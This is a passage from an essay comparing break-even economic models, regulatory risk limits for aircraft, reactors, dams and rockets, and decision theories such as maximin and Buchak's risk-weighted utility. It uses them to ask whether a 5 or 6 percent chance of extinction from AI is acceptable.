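So here half a percentage point of risk is worth several percent of national income each year, although both risks are far below 5 percent. Similarly, Growiec and Prettner's planner with θ = 1 would accept a 45 percent chance of extinction if there were no better option. This planner would therefore take the gamble at either 5 or 6 percent, but by their formula would give up 65 percent of consumption in every future year to eliminate a 5 percent chance and 71 percent to eliminate a 6 percent chance.

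### On which side do 5 and 6 percent fall?

Growiec and Prettner tabulate break-even probabilities for 80 combinations of θ, growth rate and discount rate. In the 40 with θ at 1.5 or 2, the break-even is at most about 0.3 percent, so the planner refuses at both a 5 and a 6 percent chance of extinction. In 34 others, the planner goes ahead at both. In five, the two futures can't be compared because both are infinitely valuable. The planner's decision differs between 5 and 6 percent only in the remaining combination, where θ is 1 and growth and the discount rate are both 5 percent. The break-even there is 5.5 percent, so the planner goes ahead at 5 percent and refuses at 6.

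The table has no entries between θ = 1 and θ = 1.5, the range in which the break-even chance of extinction falls to 6 percent and then 5 percent. With 30 percent growth and a 3 percent discount rate, the formula gives 6 percent at about θ = 1.21 and 5 percent at about θ = 1.23. Economists' estimates of θ span a range many times wider than that gap. Someone who knew θ exactly might find a 5 percent chance acceptable and a 6 percent chance unacceptable, but for everyone else the uncertainty about the break-even is far larger than the difference between the two chances.

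Growth and discounting matter less than the attention they get might suggest. In the published table, for θ of 1 or more, changing either alone never moves the break-even risk of extinction by a factor of ten. Changing risk aversion or the model's value for a year of life moves it by a factor of tens of thousands. Longer lives can raise it from a fraction of a percent to 25 percent or more, and counting future people can bring it back below 1 percent if they would get the benefits anyway.

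The near-pair claim therefore holds under most of these assumptions, but it offers little support for refusing at both figures, since nearly half of the published combinations allow proceeding at both. The exception is also less unusual than one cell in 80 suggests. If a year of life is worth six years of consumption, θ is 2, the discount rate is 3 percent and AI raises growth to the 10 percent that Jones assumes, Growiec and Prettner's formula gives a break-even of 5.9 percent.

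## What chances of disaster do safety rules for other technologies allow?

Break-even calculations can justify almost any chance of extinction from AI, depending on what they assume about wealth, longevity and future people. Regulators of aircraft, reactors, dams and rockets have had to set specific figures, which are far below 5 percent. People alarmed about AI often appeal to these standards. Axios, for instance, wrote that in ordinary life almost nobody would tolerate such a risk from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor.

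The figures are easy to misread because some apply to an hour of operation, some to a year and some to a single event, and the harm ranges from the loss of one aircraft to the end of humanity.

### Aircraft, reactors, dams and rockets

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) classifies a failure condition in an aircraft's systems as catastrophic if it would cause multiple deaths, normally with the loss of the aircraft. Under the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), which advises manufacturers on how to comply with the law, each such condition should have a probability on the order of 10⁻⁹ (one in a billion) or less per flight hour. As a rule, no single failure may be enough to cause a catastrophic condition, however improbable that failure is.

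The limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and guessed that faulty systems caused a tenth of them. They reasoned that systems on a new aircraft should therefore cause a severe accident no more than once in ten million hours. It proved impractical to check this by adding up every hazard on an aircraft, so they assumed that there were 100 catastrophic failure conditions and allowed each a hundredth of that rate, or 10⁻⁹ per hour. *AMJ 25.1309*, the older European guidance, states that the choice of 100 was arbitrary. The FAA has kept the limit because aircraft designed this way have been safe enough in service, but it warns that the limit is not a target for the accident rate.

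The FAA also does not treat the threshold as exact. For the rarest failures, a result up to three times the threshold could still count as "on the order of" 10⁻⁹. So even at the threshold, aviation engineers might overlook a much larger relative difference than the one between a 5 percent and a 6 percent chance, which is a factor of only 1.2.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses a benchmark for core damage, in which a reactor's fuel overheats and starts to melt, of 10⁻⁴, or 1 in 10,000, per reactor per year. Core damage may not hurt anyone outside the plant, because the containment building may hold the radioactive material in. The benchmark for a large early release, in which radioactive material escapes before people nearby can evacuate, is 10⁻⁵ per year. The NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* also records a guideline of 10⁻⁶ per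 year for any large release, but the NRC's staff spent years trying to define "large" and gave up in 1993. *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk*, a collection of such limits posted on LessWrong, lists 10⁻⁵ as the limit for core damage in France, Russia, Finland and Canada.

The American benchmarks are not conditions for a licence, because the NRC decided in 1990 that the risk estimates were too uncertain for that. A plant above 10⁻⁴ may keep running, but the NRC expects any changes its owner proposes not to raise the risk. At least five of the world's power reactors have melted down (one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima) in roughly 20,000 reactor-years of operation. That is about one meltdown per 4,000 reactor-years, which is worse than the benchmark.

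The Bureau of Reclamation, which owns many of the large dams in the western United States, considers both a dam's chance of failing and how many people the failure would kill. If a failure would kill up to ten people, its guideline is a chance of failure of no more than 1 in 10,000 a year. For dams that would kill more, the guideline is no more than 0.001 expected deaths a year, so a dam whose failure would kill 1,000 people should have at most a one-in-a-million chance of failing each year. A dam that exceeds the guideline is a candidate for repair, and the case for repair is stronger the further the dam exceeds it.

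Rocket launches have a strict risk threshold, whereas the figures for aircraft, reactors and dams are closer to guidelines. Under eCFR's *Safety criteria*, an operator may launch only if the expected number of members of the public killed or seriously injured is at most 10⁻⁴, and no member of the public faces more than a one-in-a-million chance of such harm.

| Technology | Harm | Limit as stated | Rough yearly equivalent |
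|---|---|---|---|
| Airliner | One catastrophic failure condition | 10⁻⁹ per flight hour | 3 × 10⁻⁶ per aircraft |
| Airliner | All 100 assumed conditions | 10⁻⁷ per flight hour | 3 × 10⁻⁴ per aircraft |
| US reactor | Core damage | 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year | the same |
| US reactor | Large early release | 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year | the same |
| US dam | Expected deaths | 10⁻³ per year | the same |
| US rocket | Expected public casualties | 10⁻⁴ per launch | 0.02 for the whole industry |

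The limit for aircraft is 100,000 times smaller than the limit for core damage because the two use different units, as the last column of the table shows. The aircraft limit covers one failure condition for one hour of flight, while the core damage limit covers a reactor for a year. An airliner that flies about 3,000 hours a year with 100 failure conditions at the limit would have a yearly chance of catastrophe of about 1 in 3,300, three times the reactor benchmark.

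The launch limit applies to each launch separately, so the total risk it allows grows with the number of launches. Walsh reports in *FAA Proposes Streamlining Commercial Space Licensing* that the FAA authorized 204 commercial space operations in fiscal 2025 and expects 507 a year by 2036. If every operation used its full allowance, the public could expect one casualty about every 50 years at the 2025 rate and one about every 20 years at the 2036 rate. Häggström found the same weakness in accepting a 2 percent risk for each new AI model, since those risks also add up.

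Freitas-Groff (2023) kept yearly risks separate from the risk of a single event when comparing AI with other hazards. Switching on the director's machine is a single event. It is meaningless to divide its 5 percent risk by the FAA's limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour and call the machine 50 million times too dangerous, because nobody intends to switch it on again every hour. It is fairer to compare it with the risk over a fleet's whole life. If 1,000 aircraft of one type each fly 60,000 hours, a failure condition at the FAA's limit has about a 6 percent chance of happening at least once. Aviation therefore accepts chances of 5 or 6 percent when they are spread over decades and the harm is the loss of one aircraft.

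### How regulators choose a number

One approach is to look at the risks people already accept. In 1969 the American engineer Chauncey Starr compared the death rates of activities such as flying, hunting and using electricity with the benefits people got from them. He concluded that people accept risks about 1,000 times greater when they choose them than when others impose them, that they tacitly judge risks against the death rate from disease, and that the acceptable risk rises with roughly the cube of the benefit. The weak point of his method is that it treats the risks people put up with as risks they find acceptable. When Baruch Fischhoff and other psychologists asked people directly in 1978, many thought existing risks were too high.

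Under the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's health goals, a nuclear plant should add no more than 0.1 percent to its neighbours' existing risk of dying from cancer or in an accident. In lecture notes on nuclear safety, Kadak (2008) gives a yearly American death rate from cancer of 200 in 100,000. A thousandth of that is two in a million, the limit that designers of new reactors now apply to people living within ten miles. The same notes list yearly risks of death of 15 in 100,000 from motor vehicles, 40 in 100,000 for firefighters, and 1,900 in 100,000 for US presidents, the only occupation listed with a risk above 1 percent.

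Regulators also compare a technology with its competitors. In 1980 the NRC's advisory committee proposed refusing any reactor that would cause more than ten delayed cancer deaths for every ten billion kilowatt-hours, about a year's output from a large plant. The committee estimated that pollution from a coal plant producing the same amount would kill 10 to 200 people. For rockets, the International Association for the Advancement of Space Safety wanted the danger to people on the ground to be a reasonable fraction of the danger that other forms of transport pose to them.

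These comparisons don't settle how much less likely a larger disaster should be. In 1967 F. R. Farmer of the UK Atomic Energy Authority suggested drawing a curve to show how often people should accept a reactor accident of each size. If the curve keeps the expected number of deaths constant, as the dam guideline does above ten deaths, an accident that kills ten times as many people must be ten times rarer. A steeper curve reflects a special aversion to large disasters. The NRC's advisers proposed a slight aversion of this kind. They would have raised the number of early deaths in an accident to the power of 1.2, so that an accident killing 1,000 people would count as nearly 4,000 deaths. The FAA sets a limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour for a failure that might kill a few people and 10⁻⁹ for one that would kill many. It has no stricter limit for even larger numbers of deaths, so an aircraft with 20 people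 on board and one with 500 have the same limit.

The best-known scheme for turning such numbers into decisions comes from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which set it out for nuclear power stations in 1988 and later extended it to other industries. For a member of the public, HSE treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 as intolerable and rules it out whatever the benefits, barring exceptional circumstances. It treats a yearly risk below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable, and inspectors do not normally ask for further reductions. Anyone who imposes a risk between these two limits must make it "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means reducing it until any further reduction would cost far more than the benefit is worth.

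Suppose a chemical plant exposes each of its 10,000 neighbours to a 6 percent chance of death every year, and an engineer can reduce this to 5 percent. Both risks are at least 500 times the upper line, so the plant may not operate in either case. If the chances were instead 6 and 5 in 100,000, both would be in the middle region, and the improvement would prevent one death every ten years on average. If HSE values preventing a death at 2 million pounds, the improvement is worth 200,000 pounds a year, and the owner has to make it unless the cost is grossly out of proportion to that benefit.

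The British scheme therefore agrees with the near-pair claim about risks far above the upper line, but it requires attention to much smaller differences below that line, because HSE compares costs with benefits only in the middle region. If a plant's risk is above the upper line, its owner can't get permission by showing that the plant is slightly less dangerous than it might have been. Below the line, the owner has to justify every risk that remains.

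American regulators have come close to this scheme without adopting it. The 1980 proposal had an upper limit, beyond which the NRC would refuse a reactor, and a lower goal. Even a reactor that met the goal would have had to be made safer if doing so cost less than $1 million for each delayed cancer death prevented, or $5 million for each early death. The Commission's 1986 policy has goals but no upper limit of this kind. Its advisers were recommending a "three-region approach" again in 1997, according to a later NRC transcript. At the Bureau of Reclamation, the duty to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable now applies everywhere on the chart, including below the line.

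### The Citicorp Center

Engineers in New York once had to act on yearly chances close to those in the argument. The Citicorp Center is a 59-storey tower that stands on columns at the middle of its sides instead of at its corners. In 1978, a year after it opened, its structural engineer, William LeMessurier, calculated that winds blowing against a corner would strain the frame more than he had allowed for. He had also learned that the builders had bolted joints he meant to be welded. A 400-ton concrete block near the top, called a tuned mass damper, reduced the swaying, but it ran on electricity, which a bad storm might cut off. According to Joe Morgenstern's 1995 article in *The New Yorker*, which made the story public, LeMessurier concluded that a storm strong enough to bring the tower down would come once in 55 years on average if the damper was working, and once in 16 years if it was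 not.

These are yearly chances of 1.8 and 6.3 percent. Judging by the figures in *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk*, European codes aim for about 1 in 780,000 a year for ordinary office buildings, so both chances were more than 10,000 times the target. Either one justified an emergency repair. For about two months, welders worked at night fixing steel plates over the bolted joints, and the public did not learn why.

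Deciding on the repair did not require knowing whether the power would fail. But the two figures showed that a working damper removed more than two-thirds of the danger, so the engineers arranged emergency power for it and had technicians watch over it until the welding was finished.

The size of the danger is now disputed. In 2019 engineers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology modelled the tower with modern methods and found that corner winds did not pose the special threat LeMessurier had thought they did. The bolted joints were still weaker than the welds he had specified, but the true yearly chance of collapse may have been well below 1 in 55. Even if the repair was unnecessary, it could still have been the right decision given what LeMessurier knew in 1978.

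### When everyone is at risk

Very few people have set a limit for the chance of ending humanity. AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world* collects the known cases. The oldest is from the Manhattan Project, where some physicists feared that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck recalled Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, telling her that he would have stopped if the calculated chance had been above about three in a million. The figure was slightly lower, and the work went on. Hans Bethe, who ran the theoretical division at Los Alamos, rejected this account in 1976, saying that ignition "is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible."

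Compton lived for three years after Buck published her article and never disputed it, so he probably did name such a limit. With 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, that limit amounts to about 7,000 expected deaths. Compton thought the alternative was terrible too, though he told Buck that slavery under the Nazis would be better than a real chance of ending mankind. According to Bethe, there was no such estimate, but if Buck remembered correctly, the estimate was only just below the limit, and a slightly higher one would have stopped the bomb.

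Physicists faced the question again in 1999, when newspapers reported that a new collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory might destroy the Earth. The main concern was strangelets, hypothetical lumps of matter that might convert everything they touched into more of the same. Brookhaven's director asked a committee led by Wit Busza to investigate. The committee argued from theory that the danger was not credible, and also pointed out that cosmic rays have struck the Moon for billions of years without destroying it. The Moon's survival implied an upper bound on the chance of disaster, which ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 2 in 100 billion depending on the assumptions. Physicists at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, used the frequency of exploding stars to calculate an upper bound of 1 in 50 million, which they called "safe and stringent".

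Adrian Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, objected in a paper published in final form in 2004. With six billion people alive, a chance of one in 50 million means 120 expected deaths over the ten years that the collider was to run. Kent pointed out that nobody would allow the experiment if it were certain to kill 120 people through, say, a radiation leak. The figure was an upper bound, and the true chance may well have been zero. But the physicists had offered the bound as proof of safety, so the risk had to be acceptable even if the true chance was that high. Busza's committee had called its own bounds comfortable in the first version of its report, but in the final version it declined to say what chance would be acceptable.

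Kent used the rules for radiation hazards to propose a limit on the chance of extinction of 10⁻¹⁵ a year, or 10⁻²² if future generations count as well. He also wanted experts with no stake in an experiment to agree on the limit well before anyone proposed the experiment.

Compton's limit is three billion times higher than the first of Kent's, although Compton's is for a single test and Kent's is for a year. The launch rule helps explain the gap, because its two limits give very different results when everyone is at risk. A falling rocket can hit only a few people, so a launch can easily satisfy both limits. Extinction would kill everyone, so the limit for individuals, one in a million, would allow a one-in-a-million chance of it. The limit of 10⁻⁴ expected casualties, divided among eight billion people, would allow a chance of only about 1 in 80 trillion. Compton's figure is close to the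 first result, and Kent's is closer to the second. Much of their disagreement is about whether a risk to everybody is worse than the same risk to one person, and by how much.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard textbook on AI, has proposed a limit on the risk of extinction from AI. In testimony for the lawsuit between Elon Musk and OpenAI, quoted in PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI*, he said the human race would accept something closer to 1 in 100 million per year. He reasoned that the risk should be no worse than the background risk from asteroids and similar hazards. An impact like the one that killed the dinosaurs happens about once every 100 million years.

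In another interview, *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (2025), Russell derived a similar figure from nuclear power. He said that if people accept a meltdown risk of one in ten million a year, an acceptable risk of extinction must be between one in 100 million and one in a billion, so today's AI systems are 100,000 to a million times too dangerous. That factor is right if a 10 percent chance of extinction is spread over a century, but ten times too low if it is spread over a decade.

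Russell's starting figure, the chance of a meltdown, is less well supported. The NRC's benchmark for core damage is 1 in 10,000 a year, 1,000 times higher than his figure, and Koch's *The men who made AI think it might kill us all* gives his figure as one in a million. Starting from the NRC's number, the same steps would lead to a limit between 1 in 100,000 and one in a million a year. Russell's other step allows AI a surprisingly high risk, because it makes extinction only 10 to 100 times rarer than a meltdown, which may kill nobody. With eight billion people, a chance of one in 100 million a year still means 80 expected deaths a year, or 800 in ten years, far more than the 120 in ten years that Kent thought unacceptable. The dam guideline, extended to the whole human race, would allow a chance of about 1 in 8 trillion a year.

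### What carries over to AI

The limits differ enormously, but every scheme requires greater harms to be rarer, or at least no more likely, than lesser ones. Extinction is worse than a reactor core melting, so unless something else makes up for the difference, its limit should be lower than the 1 in 10,000 a year allowed for a core melt. A 5 percent chance of extinction spread over a decade is about 0.5 percent a year, or 50 times the core melt limit, and a 6 percent chance is about 60 times. By this standard, the argument's second premise, that the threshold lies well below 5 percent, is easily true.

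Safety engineers also don't rely on probabilities alone, and AI developers could copy this without agreeing on p(doom). The FAA's rule against single points of failure applies even when the calculated chance of failure is tiny. Launch operators must plan for a rocket going wrong, usually by making sure they can destroy it in flight. Reactors have containment buildings in case the core melts.

The limits for other technologies rely on failure statistics that nobody has for AI systems escaping human control. Engineers know how often pumps and valves fail, and they combine these rates to estimate how often a whole system will fail. Even so, the FAA does not consider it feasible to quantify the mistakes of pilots and mechanics. For AI, it is doubtful that anyone could verify a 1 in 100 million chance of losing control. Russell wants developers to prove that the risk is below the limit before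 they release a product. If they have no way to prove it, his limit would ban the release even if the true risk were low enough.

If anything, a strict limit is more reasonable for AI because an AI disaster could happen only once. Flying became safe largely because investigators find the causes of crashes and regulators can ground the rest of the fleet, but nobody would be left to do either after human extinction.

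The difference in benefits is a reason to allow AI more risk. A safer aircraft design delivers nearly the same benefits as a dangerous one, so passengers lose little under a strict limit, and a country that refuses a reactor can get its electricity elsewhere. Supporters of advanced AI expect it to end most disease and make everyone far richer. If Starr's cube rule held at any scale, 37 times the benefit would justify 50,000 times the risk, enough to raise the acceptable chance of disaster from one in a million to 5 percent. The rule can't be trusted that far, since Starr fitted it to ordinary activities, but regulators clearly set their limits for technologies with ordinary benefits.

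These rules also assume that refusing is safe. If a reactor never opens, nobody nearby dies as a result. Bostrom disputes this assumption for AI by comparing humanity to a heart patient, and medicine does differ from aviation on this point. Contrary to what Axios suggests, doctors do use treatments with a 5 percent risk of death, such as some bone-marrow transplants, on patients who would probably die without them. Those patients consent to the risk and are the ones who stand to gain. For humanity as a whole, the background risk of extinction matters more than anyone's individual risk of dying, and it is very uncertain. The NRC lets a plant add a thousandth to its neighbours' existing risks. The same fraction of humanity's background risk would be one in a million a year if that risk is 0.1 percent a year, and 1 in 100 billion if it comes from asteroids alone. But the NRC's fraction is meant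 for a technology that only adds danger, so it doesn't show how much risk to allow from one that might also reduce danger.

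## Can it be wrong to proceed even when the expected benefit is larger?

Suppose the director's machine has a 5 percent chance of killing everyone, and extinction would be 17 times as bad as success would be good. Switching it on then has a positive expected value, equal to a tenth of the value of success. Many people who accepted both numbers would still refuse. Regulators' risk limits for reactors and aircraft don't show that refusing is right, because they were set for technologies with ordinary benefits. Philosophers have offered better reasons. Some hold that nobody should gamble on extinction without reliable odds. Others argue that a rational person may give bad outcomes more weight than their probability, or that nobody may gamble with other people's lives without their agreement.

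### Choosing the least bad worst outcome

Precautionary principles are rules that call for protective action against serious harm before anyone has proved that the harm is likely. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* describes many versions. Under one of the bluntest, which Martin Peterson formulated in 2003, a decision maker must reject any option with a non-zero chance of an outcome worse than some fixed level. This rule formalizes the any-chance claim and has the same defect. If crossing a street carries some chance of setting off a global catastrophe, as Häggström argues, the rule rules out nearly everything a person could do.

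In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed a more careful version. It relies on maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, repeats Gardiner's example. Under option A you either receive $100 or get shot. Under option B you either receive $50 or get a slap on the wrist. Maximin picks B, because a slap is better than a bullet. But if you knew that A almost always paid out and that B almost always ended in the slap, you might sensibly prefer A. Gardiner therefore applies maximin only under four conditions, the first three of which come from the political philosopher John Rawls:

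1. Nobody has reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
2. The people choosing care little for anything they might gain beyond what the cautious option guarantees.
3. The other options could end in ways that hardly anyone could accept.
4. The threat is realistic.

If all four hold for the machine, the director should leave it off, whatever the expected value of switching it on. The worst outcome of switching it on is extinction, while the worst outcome of leaving it off is that the world misses the benefits.

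The first condition means that nobody can combine Gardiner's principle with a precise estimate. Someone who trusts the safety team's 5 percent has a reliable probability, so the principle doesn't apply. If they distrust the figure, they can use the principle, but they can't also argue that the machine must stay off because 5 percent is too high. People often do both in public arguments about AI, quoting a p(doom) to show that the danger is large and then appealing to precaution because nobody knows how large it is.

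Sunstein describes an intermediate situation, bounded uncertainty, that is probably closer to the real one. Experts know only that a probability lies within some range. Suppose they are sure that the machine's chance of failure is above 1 percent and below 10 percent. If extinction is 99 times as bad as success is good, the break-even probability is 1 percent. The whole range lies above that, so expected value is enough to justify refusal without maximin. If extinction is 17 times as bad, the break-even probability is about 5.6 percent, which falls inside the range, so expected value can't determine whether to proceed. Maximin could then settle the decision, but the argument for using it gets weaker as the range narrows, because a very narrow range is nearly as informative as a single figure.

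Economists have long objected that maximin makes sense only for someone with infinite aversion to risk. Sunstein illustrates the objection with a choice between two options. The first has a 99.9999 percent chance of bringing great wealth and otherwise brings something terrible. The second has a 60 percent chance of a very bad outcome and otherwise brings one just short of terrible. Maximin requires choosing the second, because its worst outcome is slightly less bad, and that is absurd. Sunstein replies that maximin is meant for cases without known probabilities, and this example provides them. This seems right, and it also shows how badly the rule would serve someone who did have a figure of 5 percent.

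The second condition is the hardest to meet for AI. Sunstein notes that eliminating AI's worst outcomes would also mean losing extraordinary gains in money, health and safety, which matter a great deal to people hoping for a cure for their own disease. If people did care little about these gains, B would be small and expected value would usually favor refusal too, so the principle would add little. The economist Jonathan Aldred reads the condition differently, as saying that some outcomes are so bad that no gain can make up for them. People who badly want the benefits can then still use the principle, but only by treating the loss as infinite compared with any gain. As with an infinite L in the break-even formula, this approach fails if refusal also carries some chance of extinction.

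Sunstein's own version for catastrophic harm relaxes the second condition. In *Maximin* (2020), he calls the rule a terrible idea for regulation in general, but says it may make sense when regulators cannot assign probabilities. He says they should ask how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and how much they would lose by ruling it out. They can often answer both questions roughly without knowing any probabilities. He also warns that a society that spent whatever it took to eliminate the first of 1,000 possible catastrophes might have nothing left for the other 999, or for lesser disasters with a 90 percent chance of happening. Still, he concludes that strong protective measures are reasonable against a genuine catastrophe of unknown probability if waiting to learn more would be imprudent.

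A related rule, minimax regret, also compares losses without using probabilities. If the director refuses and the machine would have worked, her regret is B, the benefit she gave up. If she proceeds and it fails, her regret is L. Under this rule, she should choose the option with the smaller maximum regret, which means refusing whenever L is greater than B.

Under maximin and minimax regret, proceeding is equally wrong at a 5 percent and a 6 percent chance of catastrophe, because neither rule uses probabilities. It is also equally wrong at 0.1 percent and 90 percent, provided the threat is realistic, so anyone who relies on these rules to defend the first claim has to accept the second.

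### When refusal is dangerous too

The best-known objection to precaution is that refusing can also lead to catastrophe. Neil Manson made it in 2002 against what he called the catastrophe principle, which holds that the mere possibility that an activity is catastrophic is reason enough for precautions against it. Turner and Hartzell (2004), in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle*, compare the principle with Pascal's wager to explain the objection. Pascal recommended belief in the Christian God as a precaution against eternal suffering. But for all anyone knows, God punishes people who believe for that reason, in which case the precaution brings on the suffering. Similarly, leaving the machine off might deprive humanity of its only defence against some future plague, or let a more careless laboratory build a worse machine. If a bare possibility is enough, the principle forbids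 both switching the machine on and leaving it off.

Gardiner's fourth condition is meant to prevent this. Hopster writes that all scholars of the precautionary principle seem to agree that a threat must be a realistic possibility to justify precautions. The philosopher Daniel Steel also requires proportion. By this he means that a version of the principle must not forbid the precaution it recommends, and that people should choose the cheapest precaution that passes this test. In his approach, a regulator first chooses a safety target, then adopts the least demanding standard of evidence that doesn't lead to a contradiction.

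For the machine, the standard "nobody can rule it out" leads to a contradiction, since nobody can rule out the plague either. The director could raise the standard to "there is a known mechanism and some evidence that it would operate". The machine might still count as a threat under this standard while the plague no longer did, and the principle would then give a clear answer. Steel's principle also requires the least burdensome precaution, so if six months of repairs would meet the safety target, it calls for the repairs and doesn't support a permanent ban.

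This answers Manson as long as refusal is clearly the less dangerous choice. But someone who fears engineered pandemics as much as AI can cite mechanisms and evidence for pandemics too, and if a working machine would prevent them, the principle again forbids both options. To choose between two realistic catastrophes, people have to ask which is more likely, and the principle was supposed to make that question unnecessary. Even deciding whether a catastrophe is realistic may require estimating its likelihood. Sunstein remarks that anyone who dismisses an outcome as unrealistic has assigned it at least a rough probability. The philosopher David Resnik disagrees, because he counts a threat as plausible if there are good scientific arguments for it, even if it is almost impossible. Turner and Hartzell warn that if the standard of evidence is too high, the principle no longer applies to the uncertain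 cases it was made for.

*On extinction risk over time and AI*, a LessWrong post, makes a simpler argument for strict refusal that runs into the same problem. It argues that if humanity accepts a risk of extinction once for the sake of some benefit, it will find reasons to accept the next one, and enough repetitions make extinction nearly certain. Humanity must therefore refuse now, because a refusal planned for later can always be postponed. But the post allows two exceptions: AI might lower the total risk of extinction by helping with dangers such as nuclear war, or the alternative might be worse than extinction, such as a permanent world dictatorship. Nobody can tell whether either exception applies without comparing chances. A commenter also objected that AI developers don't see AI as one more risk in a series, since they expect success to make humanity safe enough to stop taking such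 risks. And repeated risks lead to near certainty only if they don't shrink fast enough. A 5 percent risk followed by risks of 2.5 percent, 1.25 percent and so on, halving for ever, adds up to less than 10 percent.

Some advocates of precaution focus on who must provide the evidence. A 1998 conference of scientists, lawyers and environmentalists at Wingspread in Wisconsin declared that the proponent of an activity should bear the burden of proof. Häggström thinks AI developers should likewise have to show convincingly that the risk is small before they release a system, and he complains that they have not. In its 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI judged that the model was probably not yet able to copy itself and gather resources on its own, and added that further research was needed. Häggström compares this with the Los Alamos report on whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere,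 which found it very unlikely but called for further work. Neither project waited for that work. A burden of proof doesn't require the public to estimate the risk exactly, but it does require a threshold, because developers have to know how small a risk they must demonstrate. If the threshold is 1 percent, a developer fails the test whether its best evidence shows a risk of 5 percent or 6 percent.

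### Giving bad outcomes extra weight

People who accept the 5 percent figure need another reason to refuse. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes pessimism about unknown probabilities from risk-avoidance, which means paying more attention to worse scenarios simply because they are worse. The philosopher Lara Buchak has built risk-avoidance into a theory of rational choice called risk-weighted expected utility. Briggs (2015), in a review of Buchak's book *Risk and Rationality*, explains that she offers the theory as an account of ideal rationality, not a description of how people behave.

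The attitude to risk in Buchak's theory concerns how a person uses the probabilities after valuing the outcomes. It differs from the relative risk aversion θ in the economic models of AI, which concerns the value of extra consumption. B and L already include the effects of θ.

Buchak calculates the value of a gamble by starting with its worst outcome and adding the possible improvement, multiplied by a weight that depends on the chance of getting it. In ordinary expected value, the weight is the chance itself. Buchak lets a cautious person use a smaller weight, r(x), where x is the chance of doing better. Briggs's lecture slides, *Risk*, illustrate the theory with r(x) = x², which gives a 90 percent chance of doing better a weight of 81 percent.

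For the machine, the worst outcome is −L, and the improvement is B + L, which comes with probability 1 − p. With the squared weight, the value of proceeding is

−L + (1 − p)²(B + L).

Refusal still counts as zero, so the director should proceed only when

p < 1 − √(L/(B + L)).

With L = 17B, the right-hand side is 1 − √(17/18), or about 2.8 percent. Expected value gave 5.6 percent.

| Chance of extinction | Expected value of proceeding | Risk-weighted value of proceeding |
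|---|---|---|
| 1% | +0.82B | +0.64B |
| 2% | +0.64B | +0.29B |
| 3% | +0.46B | −0.06B |
| 4% | +0.28B | −0.41B |
| 5% | +0.10B | −0.76B |
| 6% | −0.08B | −1.10B |

The theory therefore gives the director a principled reason to refuse at 5 percent even though the expected benefit is larger. She still has a cutoff, but it now falls between 2 and 3 percent instead of between 5 and 6. The theory also treats proceeding at 6 percent as worse than proceeding at 5. The sixth percentage point lowers the value of proceeding by 0.34B, nearly twice as much as under expected value.

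Stronger risk aversion lowers the cutoff further, but only an extreme attitude brings it near zero. With L = 17B, the director would need a weight of about x⁵⁷ to lower the cutoff to 0.1 percent. Someone with that weight would refuse to risk one unit of value on a fair coin toss for a prize of less than 10¹⁷ units. With the squared weight, the prize would only have to exceed three units, which is cautious but recognisably human. The cutoff is zero only for someone who follows maximin, giving no weight to any probability short of certainty.

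We also can't tell from a single verdict whether a person is averse to risk in Buchak's sense or thinks extinction is worse. Under expected value, a cutoff of 2.8 percent corresponds to a catastrophe about 34.5 times as bad as success is good. The director who uses the squared weight with L = 17B therefore gives the same yes-or-no answers about this machine as a colleague who maximises expected value and thinks extinction is about twice as bad as the director does.

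The main objection to Buchak's theory is that it violates the sure-thing principle, according to which a choice between two options should not depend on circumstances in which both lead to the same result. For example, suppose the director's machine has a 4 percent chance of failure, and there is an even chance that a rival laboratory already has a perfectly safe one. If the rival has one, everyone gets B and the director's machine can do no harm, so her choice matters only if the rival has none.

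Before she finds out, leaving her machine off gives an even chance of B or nothing, which is worth 0.25B under the squared weight. Switching it on gives a 2 percent chance of extinction and otherwise B, which is worth 0.29B, so she prefers to switch it on. If she learns that the rival has nothing, she faces the full 4 percent risk, which is worth −0.41B, and she refuses. If she learns that the rival has a safe machine, her choice doesn't matter. The news can only make her abandon the option she now prefers, so she has a reason to pay not to hear it. Briggs's slides list avoiding information and paying to change one's mind as problems for the theory. Someone who maximises expected value would switch the machine on even at the full 4 percent risk, whether or not she hears the news.

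Buchak's defence is that a person may reasonably care about a gamble as a whole, including how bad its worst outcome is and how likely the better ones are. The gamble before the news is safer as a whole than the one after it. This defence is fairly persuasive for a single decision, but less so for a laboratory that decides repeatedly and learns between decisions, because its safety team should not sometimes do better by declining to look at new evidence.

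Aversion to risk doesn't always favour refusal either. Suppose that leaving the machine off carries a 5 percent risk of extinction from other causes, and that a working machine would remove that risk. With the same squared weight and L = 17B, the cutoff rises from 2.8 percent to 7.7 percent. The cautious director should then switch the machine on at a 5 or 6 percent risk of catastrophe, because refusing also risks extinction and leaves the world without B even if it survives.

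### Risks imposed on other people

The squared weight describes the director's attitude to risk, but the lives of eight billion other people also depend on the result. The taxi driver in Häggström's thought experiment at least asks his passengers before he tries to jump the bridge. Häggström complains that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has asked few or perhaps none of the people whose lives his company's products may put at risk.

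The argument from rights starts from the premise that each person has a right not to be killed. It adds that this right also protects people from risks of death they haven't agreed to, and that benefits to others, however large, don't cancel it. This second step is incompatible with deciding by expected value alone. The encyclopedia article *Risk Ethics* notes that utilitarians draw no moral distinction between exposing yourself to a serious danger for some advantage and exposing somebody else to it for the same purpose.

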